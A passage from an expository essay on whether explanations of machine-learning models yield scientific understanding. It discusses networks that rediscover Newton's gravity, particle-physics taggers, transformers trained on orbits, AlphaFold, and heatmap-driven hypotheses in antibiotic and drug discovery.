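where **r** is the displacement between the bodies and *r* its length. This is Newton's law, in which the force weakens with the square of the distance. The formula also predicted orbits better than the network it came from, whose predictions drifted away from the true orbits after several months.

The masses fitted with the network were wrong by 9.1% on average. Replacing the small neural network with the formula and fitting the masses again reduced the error to 1.6%. The remaining errors were mostly in bodies that barely affect the others. A body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, so it can be estimated only from the body's pull on its neighbours. The masses of Mercury and Venus, which have no moons, were hard to estimate.

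Beisbart summed up this study as "explanation in, explanation out" because the researchers built in Newton's second and third laws and the assumption that no direction in space is special. They imposed the latter by rotating the data at random during training. If the force between two bodies depends only on their displacement and masses, this assumption means that it must point along the line between them. The researchers still had to learn from the data how the force varies with distance and mass, and what the masses are. Beisbart considers this a significant achievement, given how many bodies interact at once.

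He adds that the regression showed only that certain numbers in the network match Newtonian forces, and that the interpretation of them as forces comes from people. That is true, but the design supports this interpretation unusually well. The model calculates every acceleration from these numbers, so it certainly uses them.

### Finding the variables

Lemos and colleagues specified the quantities their network worked with. In 2020, Raban Iten and colleagues tried to get a network to find the relevant quantities itself. It had to compress its observations into a few numbers and answer questions from those numbers alone. In one experiment, it received simulated angles of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and had to predict those angles at later times. It compressed them into two numbers, which were combinations of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun. Boge and Mosig point out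 that plotting a network's inner activity against known quantities, as Iten's group did, reveals both what the network has learned and how it encodes it.

The network seems to have switched from an Earth-centred to a Sun-centred description, as Copernicus did, but its design helped. The researchers required the two numbers to change by a constant amount at each time step. Angles seen from the Sun change this way if the orbits are circular, but the angle of Mars seen from Earth does not, because Mars sometimes appears to move backwards.

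*Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) describes a similar network for gravity, whose inner quantities were linear combinations of distance and velocity. Such mixtures are expected because a network that stores *r* + *v* and *r* − *v* can recover *r* and *v* by adding and subtracting, so it can make the same predictions as one that stores them separately. Physicists recognised the mixture because they already had the concepts of distance and velocity. In an unfamiliar system, they would not know which of the infinitely many possible combinations to treat as physical concepts.

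### Adding and removing known quantities

Particle physicists have tested whether networks contain known quantities by adding those quantities to the inputs or removing them. In *Searching for Exotic Particles in High-Energy Physics with Deep Learning* (2014), Baldi's group found that a deep network could nearly do without the quantities that physicists usually calculate for it. The group used simulated collisions that produce either top quarks or hypothetical Higgs bosons. As *Deep Learning From Four Vectors* (2022) explains, both processes lead to two W bosons and two bottom quarks, so the particles in the detector look much alike. The networks received 21 basic measurements, seven quantities that physicists calculate from them, or both. The table gives the AUC for each.

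| Inputs | Shallow network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| 21 basic measurements | 0.733 | 0.880 |
| 7 calculated quantities | 0.777 | 0.800 |
| Both | 0.816 | 0.885 |

Adding the physicists' seven quantities to the measurements raised the shallow network's AUC by 0.083 but the deep network's by only 0.005. The deep network also did much better with the measurements than with the seven quantities, so the quantities leave out something useful.

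*Deep Extreme Feature Extraction* (2016) interprets the result less favourably. According to the paper, adding the seven quantities made so little difference because the deep network doesn't fully use either set of inputs. The scores can't rule this out, nor can they show that the network calculates a particle's mass, since another quantity with the same information would work equally well.

To remove a quantity, Chang's group used data planing, a weighting method they describe in *What is the Machine Learning?* (2017). Suppose that 80% of the collisions of interest have a high mass, compared with 20% of the ordinary ones. A physicist gives each high-mass collision of interest a weight of 0.625 and each low-mass one a weight of 2.5, then swaps these weights for the ordinary collisions. High and low masses now have equal weight in both groups, so mass no longer helps to tell the groups apart.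 She then trains a new network on the weighted data and observes how much worse it does.

*Mass Agnostic Jet Taggers* (2019) applied planing to jets, the sprays of particles that quarks and gluons produce in a detector. A network trained on data weighted to remove information about jet mass reached an AUC of 0.778, nearly 11% below the same network trained on unweighted data. However, the weights also affect any other quantity that varies with mass, so the drop measures the combined importance of mass and those quantities.

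Planing works best when physicists already suspect which quantities matter. It can also reveal a gap in their knowledge. If a network still beats chance after they remove every quantity they can think of, it must be using something else.

### What a network uses to tell quarks from gluons

*The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* (Vent, Winterhalder and Plehn, 2025) examines a network that classifies jets as coming from a quark or a gluon. The dataset had 300,000 simulated jets of each kind, and the network was trained on 400,000 of the total. The network reduces each jet to 64 numbers before classifying it. Vent and colleagues computed the principal components of these numbers, which are the uncorrelated directions in which they vary most. A classifier using only five components matched the full network's AUC of 0.902, and three were enough for more than 0.89.

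They then compared the first three components with quantities that physicists already use.

- The first follows the number of particles in the jet and, to a lesser degree, the variety of particle types.
- The second follows how the energy spreads out from the jet's axis.
- The third follows how evenly the particles share the energy.

The label for the first component is the most secure, because theory predicts that particle number should matter. Gluons carry a larger colour charge than quarks (3 versus 4/3, in the usual units), so they radiate more and produce more particles. For the third component, Vent and colleagues tried various combinations of quantities after subtracting what was correlated with particle number and jet width. A good match is less surprising when there are enough combinations to choose from.

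The study is also about simulated jets. The difference between quark and gluon jets is clear only in the simplest approximation of the theory, and the labels depend on the simulation program. Vent and colleagues repeated their analysis with a second program. Components learned from the first program's jets still worked, although all the classifiers did somewhat worse. This suggests that the network learned more than the quirks of one program, but the two programs could share mistakes about real jets.

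The explanation of why gluon jets contain more particles came from theory. Studying the network showed that three or four familiar ideas account for nearly all the information it needs to tell the jets apart.

### A transformer that predicts orbits

All these physicists either designed their network around known physics or searched it for known quantities. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a general-purpose network would learn Newton's mechanics by itself. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the transformer predicted which bins a planet would occupy next, much as a language model predicts the next word. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

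Kepler could also predict orbits, by describing them as ellipses. Newton's mechanics explained the ellipses and applied to many other problems. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the transformer was more like Kepler or Newton by examining how it generalised from a few examples. Many rules fit a small dataset, so the rule a learner settles on reveals its inductive bias, meaning what it tends to assume. In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's future depends entirely on its state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.

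The researchers therefore made 100 small datasets, each using a different simple function of the state as the answer. They trained a separate copy of the transformer on each and compared the copies' answers for new orbits. If the transformer had organised orbits by their Newtonian state, the copies would have given similar answers for orbits in similar states. Instead, they often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

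In a second test, they trained the model further to predict forces. It did badly even on our solar system, where they had given it 1% of the true forces as examples. They then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and applied symbolic regression to its predictions for five samples. Each sample gave a different formula, and one of them, *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), doesn't contain the distance. For a model that received the true states as inputs, symbolic regression gave Newton's law in every sample.

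The test of forces may have been partly unfair because the orbits contained little information about the planets' masses, which Newton's formula requires. A planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, and the simulations left out the pull of planets on one another. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this objection by training another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each body visibly moves the other. Symbolic regression still returned an incorrect formula, *F* ∝ *m*₁/*e*ʳ.

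An experiment with the board game Othello gives a clue to what predictive networks learn instead of a system's laws. Researchers took a network that predicts moves and trained it to reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right. It had kept only as much of the board as it needed to predict the next move.

### Two replies

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the bins, because a transformer starts out treating neighbouring bins as unrelated and has to learn from the data that they are close together. They examined the transformer from the original study with a linear probe, which tries to reconstruct a quantity as a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers. The probe reconstructed a bin's position with an *R*² of only 0.86, where 1 is perfect. A network that represents positions this poorly can't accurately calculate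 distances or their squares.

They trained new transformers on simulated elliptical orbits, using exact coordinates instead of bins. They added noise to the past positions during training to make the transformers less sensitive to their own small errors. They also varied how many past positions a transformer could use, and probed for the force and the shape of the ellipse.

| Past positions available | *R*² for the force | *R*² for the shape of the ellipse |
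|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The transformer given two positions resembled Newton's laws, and the one given 100 resembled Kepler's. Both learned from the same orbits but organised them differently, which makes them a real example of what Oh and Jin illustrated with their two perfect predictors. The Keplerian transformer predicted more accurately, so a scientist who picked the best predictor and interpreted it faithfully would have found ellipses but no forces.

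The Newtonian result depended on a hint. For a short time step Δ*t*, a planet's next position is approximately

*x*(next) ≈ 2*x*(now) − *x*(previous) + *a*Δ*t*²

where *a* is its acceleration. A transformer that receives two positions has everything in this formula except the acceleration, so it has to work that out in some form. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew that Newtonian mechanics requires exactly two. All their orbits also had the same central mass, so the experiment did not test whether a transformer can learn how force depends on mass.

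*The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that the original test destroyed what it was meant to measure. Vafa and colleagues had changed the transformer's parameters when they trained it to predict forces. Internò and colleagues repeated the experiment but left the parameters alone and used a linear probe to predict the forces. On 50 test sets outside the range of the training data, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces. After further training of the whole transformer, the correlation was 0.05. A probe that used only the raw positions reached 0.45, so the first probe's accuracy depended partly on what the transformer had computed.

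They trace the damage to the further training data, which contained stars of only one mass. Speed and distance became harder to read from the transformer's internal activations, while mass did not. Even the undamaged transformer had learned Newton's law only roughly. The forces read out by the probe were off by about 25% on average, and symbolic regression found a 1/*r*² term plus an extra term that is not in Newton's law.

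Testing a network by training it further can also overstate what it had already learned. In simulated supernova explosions, where the networks predicted poorly, linear probes found almost no trace of the gas's internal energy, with correlations of about 0.2 at most. After further training of a whole network, the correlation was 0.71, but that network had learned about the energy during the test.

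These replies show that Vafa and colleagues' result doesn't hold for transformers in general, because it depended on the bins, the number of past positions and the testing method. They don't show that a transformer uses forces to predict orbits. Vafa and colleagues had already noted that one can often read many different quantities from the same inner numbers, and that a probe doesn't show which one the network uses. To find out, researchers could change the inner numbers that encode the force and check whether the predicted position moves as Newton's law requires.

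The replies do not overturn the practical part of the original finding. A transformer that predicted orbits almost perfectly was of little help when researchers trained it on a new question about the same orbits, whereas Newton's mechanics is valuable because it helps with new questions.

### AlphaFold and the folding of proteins

Biology has a dispute similar to the one about orbits, but the stakes are higher and the physics is only partly known. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Scientists had tried for half a century to predict this shape from the amino acid sequence when DeepMind's AlphaFold2 succeeded, after training on about 170,000 known structures. The achievement later won a Nobel Prize.

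The science writer Philip Ball objected in 2020 that AlphaFold finds correlations between sequence and structure but does not describe the mechanism of folding. In a passage that Boge and Mosig quote, he wrote that it "doesn't so much solve the protein-folding problem as evade it". Boge and Mosig use AlphaFold to argue against Sullivan's view of link uncertainty, since the model does not explain why proteins fold as they do even though a lot of good evidence connects it to real proteins.

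AlphaFold can avoid much of the physics because it compares the protein's sequence with those of related proteins from other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one is often accompanied by a compensating mutation in the other. Such pairs show which parts of the chain lie close together, without any calculation of forces.

In 2022, James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov withheld the related sequences from AlphaFold and gave it candidate structures for a protein, some close to the real one and others far from it. AlphaFold's confidence scores ranked the candidates by quality as well as the best specialised methods did. Roney and Ovchinnikov concluded that AlphaFold had learned an approximate energy function. A protein normally settles into a shape with low energy, so a function that gives the energy of any shape would identify the right one, but there are far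 too many shapes to try. On their account, AlphaFold uses the related sequences to find the right region of possible shapes and its energy function to rank the shapes there.

This is good evidence that AlphaFold does more than look up patterns in related sequences. It is weaker evidence that AlphaFold has learned a physical energy function, because a network could also rank structures correctly by how closely they resemble the proteins it was trained on, which have low energy too.

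The two interpretations lead to different predictions about what happens when the physics of a familiar protein is changed. In a 2025 study, Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested AlphaFold3 and similar systems, which also predict where small molecules attach to a protein. They took an enzyme that binds the molecule ATP and, in the computer, replaced the amino acids that hold ATP in place. In one version they removed the side chains that attract ATP, and in another they filled the pocket with bulky ones. The systems mostly still placed ATP in the pocket, sometimes with overlapping atoms. This suggests that they relied heavily on examples of ATP in similar proteins in their training data.

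A biologist can use an energy function to work out which shape is stable, but the order in which the parts of the chain come together is a separate question that neither study addresses. Carlos Outeiral, Daniel Nissley and Charlotte Deane studied that order in 2022 by comparing the intermediate structures that AlphaFold2 and seven other programs produce with experiments on how real proteins fold. The intermediate structures contained some information about folding, but predicted it worse than a trivial rule based on features such as the length of the chain.

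So Ball was right about the mechanism of folding, although AlphaFold seems to have learned more about what makes a structure stable than his description allows. Boge and Mosig, following Räz and Beisbart, suggest that biologists can gain objectual understanding from AlphaFold. With predicted structures for huge numbers of proteins, they can see which shapes are common and how shapes relate to sequences. They still need an account of the forces and steps involved to explain why a given protein folds.

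### Building mechanisms into the model

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) argue in *From Observation to Insight* that looking for mechanisms after training is the wrong approach. They say that methods for interpreting a network describe the network rather than the world, and that training a network on predictions alone does not lead it to organise what it learns as a scientist would. Their starkest example is Vafa and colleagues' transformer. The two replies make that example less stark than they suggest, but also support part of their argument, because Liu and colleagues obtained a Newtonian transformer by changing how it learned.

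Posner and colleagues propose "mechanistic world models", which would learn a collection of reusable mechanisms. They define a mechanism as a set of variables together with a function that describes how they change. The aim is to account for as many observations as possible with as few mechanisms as possible, so a new observation would usually require a new combination of old mechanisms rather than a new mechanism. This is close to Kitcher's idea of explanation as unification. So far, the proposal is a blueprint for future systems.

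As Oh and Jin stressed, a mechanism that researchers build into a network is an assumption. The studies of orbits differ considerably in how much they left the network to learn from the data.

| Study | What the researchers fixed | What the data decided |
|---|---|---|
| Lemos and colleagues | Forces between pairs of bodies, Newton's second and third laws, no special direction in space | How force depends on distance and mass, and the masses themselves |
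| Iten and colleagues | Two inner numbers that change at a constant rate | Which quantities the two numbers stand for |
| Liu and colleagues, with two past positions | The next position depends only on the last two | How acceleration depends on position |

If gravity weakened with the cube of the distance, Lemos and colleagues' method could have shown it. But their model could not represent a force that acts on three bodies jointly, or one that depends on velocity. If such a force existed, the model would have predicted badly, and the researchers would have known that an assumption was wrong but not which one.

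Posner and colleagues want to assume less than this, mainly that mechanisms are few and reusable. That may not be enough to find the right mechanisms. An ellipse with the Sun at one focus is also a simple pattern that applies to every planet. For a single planet circling a star, the ellipse and Newton's law fit equally well, and a preference for simplicity could favour either. Their predictions differ when planets pull on one another or when moons circle a planet that is itself circling the Sun. Vafa and colleagues left out the pull between planets, and Liu and colleagues simulated one planet at a time, so ellipses described their orbits perfectly. Lemos and colleagues used real orbits, including those of the moons, which a model limited to ellipses around the Sun could not have predicted.

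## How an explanation becomes a tested hypothesis

Even if there is no known mechanism to compare her network with, the microbiologist can still use her heatmap to form a hypothesis and test it in an experiment. If all the evidence for her claim then comes from the experiment, the network's opacity may not matter.

### Discovery and justification

Duede (2022) defends this view in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*. He distinguishes the context of discovery, in which scientists arrive at an idea, from the context of justification, in which they show that it is right. This distinction goes back at least to Hans Reichenbach in 1938. A scientist who presents a network's output as a finding has to give reasons for it, and the network's opacity hides those reasons. If she uses the output only to decide what to pursue, Duede thinks a record of accurate predictions is reason enough.

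One of his two examples comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians describe knots by invariants, numbers that stay the same however someone deforms the loop. Some invariants are geometric and others, such as the signature, are algebraic, and nobody had proved a connection between the two. In 2021, Alex Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric invariants. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, which suggested that a connection exists. They then calculated that the network's loss was most sensitive to three inputs, the real and imaginary parts of a quantity μ and another quantity λ.

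The mathematicians combined these into a new invariant, the slope, which is the real part of λ/μ. They found knots that violated their first conjecture about it, refined the conjecture and proved the result. For some constant *c* and every knot *K* in a large class called hyperbolic knots,

|2σ(*K*) − slope(*K*)| ≤ *c* vol(*K*) inj(*K*)⁻³

where σ is the signature, and vol and inj are two geometric measures, the volume and the injectivity radius. The proof makes no use of the network.

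Duede's other example is a network that Phoebe DeVries and colleagues trained in 2018 to predict where aftershocks would occur in the year after a large earthquake. It had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory, and its forecasts were largely uncorrelated with the theory's. The researchers searched known physical quantities for ones that matched the network's forecasts. They found that three, including the maximum change in shear stress, accounted for nearly all the variation in the forecasts. Geophysicists had not considered these three relevant. Duede argues that the revised theory is justified because it fits basic physics and predicts better than the old one, whether or not the network represents these quantities.

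The knot example is clearer because a proof settles the question completely. The mathematicians did use a model explanation, but Duede replies that the gradients only saved them time, since they could have tried different combinations of inputs until they found the most predictive ones. He says the earthquake example involved no such interpretive step. This seems too strict, because comparing a network's forecasts with known quantities can show what it has learned, even if not how. In both examples, an explanation narrowed the search, and the researchers could test the resulting hypothesis without trusting the explanation.

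*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) argues that a genuine discovery must be highly interpretable, so that people can check it, and highly explainable, so that they can relate it to earlier knowledge. This conflicts with Duede's view only if the network's output is itself the discovery. The theorem about knots meets both requirements, although the network that suggested it does not.

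### Choosing what to test

Even if proofs and experiments provide all the justification, an explanation can still help researchers choose what to test. Zednik and Boelsen call this exploration. They hope to get causal hypotheses from counterfactual explanations, and they think heatmaps and SHAP can reveal unnoticed regularities. They also see a use in cognitive science, where researchers want to know which algorithms the brain uses. A network trained on a task similar to one the brain performs may have learned a similar algorithm, so an account of how the network works can serve as a hypothesis about the brain.

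One example is a 2016 study by Radoslaw Cichy and colleagues, who compared people's brain activity with the activity of an object recognition network for the same 118 pictures. For every pair of pictures, they measured how much the activity differed in the network and in the brain. The two sets of differences matched in an order that followed the stages of human vision. The comparison also provided evidence that the parietal cortex helps people categorise objects. A match like this shows that the network and the brain treat the same pictures as alike, but they could do so through different steps, so a shared algorithm remains a hypothesis.

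Scientists can measure how useful such suggestions are. Suppose the microbiologist has 100 chemical groups to choose from, five of which kill bacteria, and can test only ten. If she picks ten at random, she will find 0.5 effective groups on average. If she tests the ten that her heatmaps highlight most and three are effective, she will have found six times as many. But she should compare the heatmaps with simpler methods too. If she would also have found three by choosing the groups that are most common among the compounds that kill bacteria, the heatmaps gave her no advantage over counting.

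An explanation can also matter after the test, because laboratory tests, unlike proofs, are sometimes wrong. Duede's sharp division overlooks this. Suppose her test detects 90% of effective groups but also gives a positive result for 5% of ineffective ones. If a group she picked at random had a 5% chance of being effective, a positive result raises that chance to 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.0475), or about 49%. If a group she chose from the heatmaps had a 30% chance, the same result raises it to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.035), or about 89%. She can use the higher figure only if she has evidence for the 30%, such as the results of earlier tests on groups she chose the same way.

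### From a heatmap to a hypothesis

Boge and Mosig describe how scientists can turn a few coloured atoms, which an experiment cannot confirm or refute, into a hypothesis. They define explainable AI narrowly as methods that explain how models work, and broadly as also including methods that reveal the patterns in the data that a model uses. Data planing counts only in the broad sense, because it can show what a network relies on but not how the network uses it. LIME can serve both purposes.

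These patterns may come from a mechanism in the world, so revealing them can help explain a phenomenon. Boge and Mosig conclude that scientists need to understand the method's output, such as a list of features, but not necessarily how the model behaves in general. They disagree with Räz and Beisbart on this point.

Before the output can explain the phenomenon, scientists have to combine it with domain knowledge to form a hypothesis that predicts the results of new experiments. Boge and Mosig take the requirement to make predictions from Heather Douglas, who argued in 2009 that a scientific explanation must provide testable ones. Without such predictions, they warn, scientists may end up with "just so stories", like the evolutionary explanations that Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised in 1979. With enough effort, someone can invent an evolutionary advantage for any trait, and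 a chemist could probably invent an explanation for any heatmap in the same way. Oh and Jin similarly require support from outside the model.

Schuhmacher, Schörner and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Falsifiable Explanations of Machine Learning Models*, propose a scheme that meets these requirements in medical imaging. (Mosig is an author of both papers, so their agreement is not independent support.) Normally, researchers take an image of a tissue sample, the model returns a diagnosis, and the only claim they test is that this matches the recorded diagnosis. The scheme goes further:

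1. The model returns an interpretable representation, such as a heatmap, along with its diagnosis.
2. Researchers combine the representation with what they know about the disease to form a hypothesis about the sample.
3. They derive a claim about what a different experiment on the sample will show.
4. They run the experiment and compare the result with the claim.

The hypothesis has to be about the tissue, because looking at the image again can't reveal whether the highlighted cells carry cancer mutations. Researchers can test it by cutting out the highlighted region and analysing its genes. If the hypothesis holds up, they can build it into the next version of the model.

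### Tests that separate rival hypotheses

Schuhmacher and colleagues call such explanations falsifiable, a term from Karl Popper's philosophy of science. Boge and Mosig prefer to think in degrees of support, partly because any threshold for rejecting a hypothesis is arbitrary. They use a measure of how well a hypothesis *H* explains a piece of evidence *E*, which Jonah Schupbach developed with Jan Sprenger:

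explanatory power = [P(*H*|*E*) − P(*H*|not *E*)] / [P(*H*|*E*) + P(*H*|not *E*)]

Here P(*H*|*E*) is the probability of *H* given *E*. The measure is 1 if *H* explains *E* perfectly, 0 if *H* is irrelevant to *E*, and −1 if *H* would perfectly explain the absence of *E*.

The microbiologist's hypothesis, *H*, is that her chemical group kills bacteria. The rival hypothesis is that another part of the molecule kills them and the group only occurs alongside it. She gives each a probability of 0.5. A chemist then makes the compound without the group, and it no longer kills bacteria. The probability of this result, *E*, is 0.9 if *H* is true and 0.1 if the rival is true.

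- The overall probability of *E* was 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.
- P(*H*|*E*) is 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9.
- P(*H*|not *E*) is 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1.
- The explanatory power of *H* is (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8.

For the rival, the same calculation gives −0.8. If the microbiologist had instead checked more of the network's predictions within her collection, success would have had a probability of 0.9 under both hypotheses, so the probability of *H* would have stayed at 0.5 and its explanatory power would have been 0.

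Schupbach uses the measure to say when new evidence rules out a rival hypothesis. The two hypotheses must compete and both explain the earlier evidence, and one must explain the new result while the other would explain its absence. Boge and Mosig give the example of scurvy. James Lind showed in the eighteenth century that lemons cure it, and the British navy gave every sailor a daily ration from 1797. Yet the remedy kept failing for more than a century, because people boiled the juice, stored it in copper or used West Indian limes instead of Mediterranean lemons. If any citrus juice cured scurvy, these juices should have worked too. Their failure suggested that the cure was a substance that only fresh lemons contain in sufficient amounts, and in the 1930s researchers identified it as vitamin C.

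### Tumours, microsatellites and caffeine

Boge and Mosig apply their requirements to three studies, two of tumours and one of drugs.

Schuhmacher and colleagues trained a network to distinguish images of tissue with tumours from images of tissue without them. Its activation maps highlighted coherent regions, which suggested that it had learned to recognise cancerous cells, but it might have been responding to something else, such as bright pixels. To check, the researchers stained the samples with hematoxylin and eosin, which let them identify tumours independently of the network, and the results agreed with the maps. Boge and Mosig count this as a test of an explanation of the model, because the hypothesis is about why the network gave its answers, not why tumours form.

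Even as an explanation of the model, it needs a further test, because the staining shows that the highlighted regions contain tumour, but not that the network's answer depended on them. *Explainable AI for Computational Pathology Identifies Model Limitations and Tissue Biomarkers* reports that attention maps in other pathology networks often highlight regions that do not directly influence the prediction. Many such networks learn only from labels for whole slides. According to *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine*, researchers cut each slide into small patches, and the network infers which ones contain tumour on the assumption that a cancer slide has at least one such patch and a cancer-free slide has none. The network could therefore label a cancer slide correctly by finding one obvious tumour patch and missing the others.

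The microsatellite study connects its model to tumour biology but does not add to existing theory. In some tumours, defects in the genes that repair DNA cause errors to build up in repetitive stretches called microsatellites. Doctors want to identify these tumours because they respond differently to immunotherapy. In 2023, Sophia Wagner and colleagues trained a network that does this accurately from tissue images and produces eight heatmaps. One highlighted regions rich in mucus, which pathologists already associated with this type of tumour. Boge and Mosig point out that this interpretation relies almost entirely on background knowledge. The known mechanism was needed to interpret the heatmaps, so their agreement with it does not test the mechanism. The heatmaps could have led to a new claim if they had highlighted something the mechanism does not explain.

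The study that Boge and Mosig consider successful is about compounds that act on two proteins. Feldmann, Philipps and Bajorath (2021), in *Explainable machine learning predictions of dual-target compounds reveal characteristic structural features*, compared 52 compounds that act on both the enzyme MAOB and the A2a adenosine receptor with 5,498 compounds recorded as acting on only one of them. Their models, a type of random forest, used only the compounds' chemical structure and had an average accuracy of 95% across the two classes. When they applied the models to a different pair of proteins, the models did no better than guessing.

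Feldmann and colleagues took the five features with the highest Shapley values from each dual-target compound that the model classified correctly, and kept the ten that occurred most often. In many compounds, these features together made up the structure of caffeine. Caffeine was present in 27 of the 52 dual-target compounds and 135 of the 5,498 others, so 17% of the compounds with caffeine were dual-target, compared with about 0.5% of those without it. The model also wrongly classified nearly all of the 135 as dual-target, which is further evidence that it relied on caffeine.

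This suggests the hypothesis that the caffeine structure causes compounds of a certain class to act on both proteins. That structure can't be the only cause, because some dual-target compounds had a different ring instead. Feldmann and colleagues searched the literature and found a 2008 study of caffeine derivatives that act on both proteins.

| Study | Hypothesis | Test | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
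| Tumours | The highlighted regions are tumour | Staining the same samples | Why the model gives its answers |
| Microsatellites | The highlighted tissue results from the known mechanism | None beyond agreement with that mechanism | The disease, but nothing new |
| Caffeine | The caffeine structure causes activity against both proteins | A literature search | A new claim about a class of compounds |

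### Whether a literature search is enough

Boge and Mosig think that after this search, a real connection between caffeine and dual activity was "the only reasonable explanation that remained". The 2008 experiments came before the hypothesis, but old results can still test a new hypothesis if nobody used them to construct it. Boge and Mosig say that the compounds in the 2008 study were clearly distinct from those in the dataset.

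Still, a search like this is a weak test. Feldmann and colleagues note that many of the 135 compounds may never have been tested on both proteins. For 17 of them, they found records of activity against the second protein that was too weak to meet their cut-off. If chemists test caffeine derivatives on both proteins more often than they test other compounds, caffeine will look special in both the database and the literature, so the search cannot rule out uneven testing as the explanation.

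Suppose a search has a 95% chance of finding caffeine derivatives that act on both proteins if caffeine is the cause. If it isn't, the chance is still 70%, because some derivatives will act on both for other reasons and chemists are more likely to publish successes. Finding such derivatives raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to only 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.7), or 58%. The hypothesis's explanatory power is 0.6, which is high only because finding none would have counted heavily against it. The search does not meet Schupbach's condition for ruling out a rival, since the rival also predicts the result.

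Boge and Mosig suggest better tests. Chemists could alter the caffeine part of a compound and check whether the compound still acts on both proteins. They could also test a varied set of compounds with caffeine and a varied set without it. Model explanations could help them choose the compounds. *Explaining Multiclass Compound Activity Predictions Using Counterfactuals and Shapley Values* (Lamens and Bajorath, 2023) identifies small changes to compounds that flip a model's prediction between single and dual activity. Each original compound and its altered version would be a useful pair to test in the laboratory.

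The hypothesis may also need to be more specific. *Explaining Accurate Predictions of Multitarget Compounds with Machine Learning Models* (Lamens and Bajorath, 2023) unexpectedly found that models built for single-target compounds can also predict multitarget compounds accurately. This could mean that a compound acts on two proteins just because it has the features needed for each, without any feature specific to dual activity. Experiments that alter different parts of the caffeine structure could show whether both proteins depend on the same part.

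### Illusions of understanding

An explanation can also discourage people from testing it. In *Nature* in 2024, Lisa Messeri and M. J. Crockett warned that AI meant to improve scientists' understanding can impede it, because scientists' cognitive limitations leave them open to three illusions.

- **Explanatory depth**: scientists believe they understand a phenomenon better than they do.
- **Exploratory breadth**: they believe they are considering every testable hypothesis, but consider only those they can test with AI.
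- **Objectivity**: they believe their tools have no point of view, although the tools reflect particular data and choices.

Mengaldo (2025), in *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science*, shares these concerns but thinks explanation methods can help address them because they keep human reasoning involved. He calls the data that a model relied on the "machine view". Scientists have more reason to trust the model if this view agrees with what they already know, and something to investigate if it doesn't. He requires the machine view to be accurate, reproducible and understandable.

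Mengaldo's example is a network that predicts heatwaves in Indochina. According to ChatGPT's summary of the explanation, the network relied mainly on rising temperatures, with support from high pressure and water vapour, all in line with what meteorologists already knew. Mengaldo acknowledges that the explanation might change with a larger map or different variables. He also assumes for the sake of the example that the network is causal, which is often what scientists need to find out.

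Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, argue more broadly for combining explanation methods with causal reasoning to discover mechanisms. They accept that explanations can be illusory and need rigorous validation. In their best example, researchers used SHAP to identify the most important structures in a turbulent flow, then trained a control system to act on them. This reduced drag more effectively than training the system to reduce drag directly. The result supports the idea that these structures cause drag, but targeting them may simply have given the control system a clearer signal to learn from. Training another system to act on randomly chosen structures would help distinguish between these possibilities.

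*Review of "Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science"*, a referee's report on Mengaldo's paper, replies that explanation methods could strengthen all three illusions. People may stop looking deeper once they have an explanation, consider only hypotheses that AI can test, and mistake an explanation specific to one dataset for an objective one. The referee also points out that a disagreement between the machine view and existing knowledge can lead to false "knowledge" as well as discoveries, and adds that comparing the two views can only reveal why people think the model relied on certain data.

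Testing works well against the illusion of depth, because someone whose prediction fails learns that she understood less than she thought. It does less to correct the illusion of breadth. If the microbiologist tests only the groups that her heatmaps highlight, she will never discover that an impurity kills the bacteria, because impurities are not among the network's inputs. She could reserve some tests for ideas from other sources and for groups picked at random. Testing random groups would also let her check whether the heatmaps are better than chance.

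## Biological and medical findings that began with a model explanation

In five recent projects, researchers used a model explanation to reach a claim about living things. Their tests ranged from experiments on infected mice to new measurements of the same patients, and what they can justifiably claim depends on the test they used.

### A class of antibiotics

In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, Felix Wong and colleagues (2024) tested 39,312 compounds for toxicity to human cells and for activity against *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of skin and bloodstream infections. They trained graph neural networks, which treat a molecule as atoms linked by bonds, to predict both properties. Then they applied the networks to 12,076,365 other compounds.

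For compounds with high predicted activity and low predicted toxicity, the researchers looked for a "rationale", a connected piece of the molecule that the networks would score as active on its own. A search program cut away atoms and bonds in many different orders and kept the pieces that still scored well. The rationale describes the networks, but it also suggests a hypothesis about bacteria, that compounds sharing this piece form a class of antibiotics.

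Wong and colleagues tested 283 compounds in the laboratory and found that the active ones were concentrated in the classes defined by rationales. One class worked against methicillin-resistant *S. aureus* (MRSA) and vancomycin-resistant enterococci. In mice with MRSA infections of the skin or thigh, compounds from this class reduced the number of bacteria about tenfold.

These experiments support a causal claim about the compounds, because adding a compound to a culture or giving it to a mouse is an intervention. The evidence about the shared piece is weaker. Molecules that share a large piece tend to be alike in other ways too, so the fact that active compounds cluster in a class doesn't show which atoms matter. Chemists can test the piece's role by comparing compounds that differ only in that piece.

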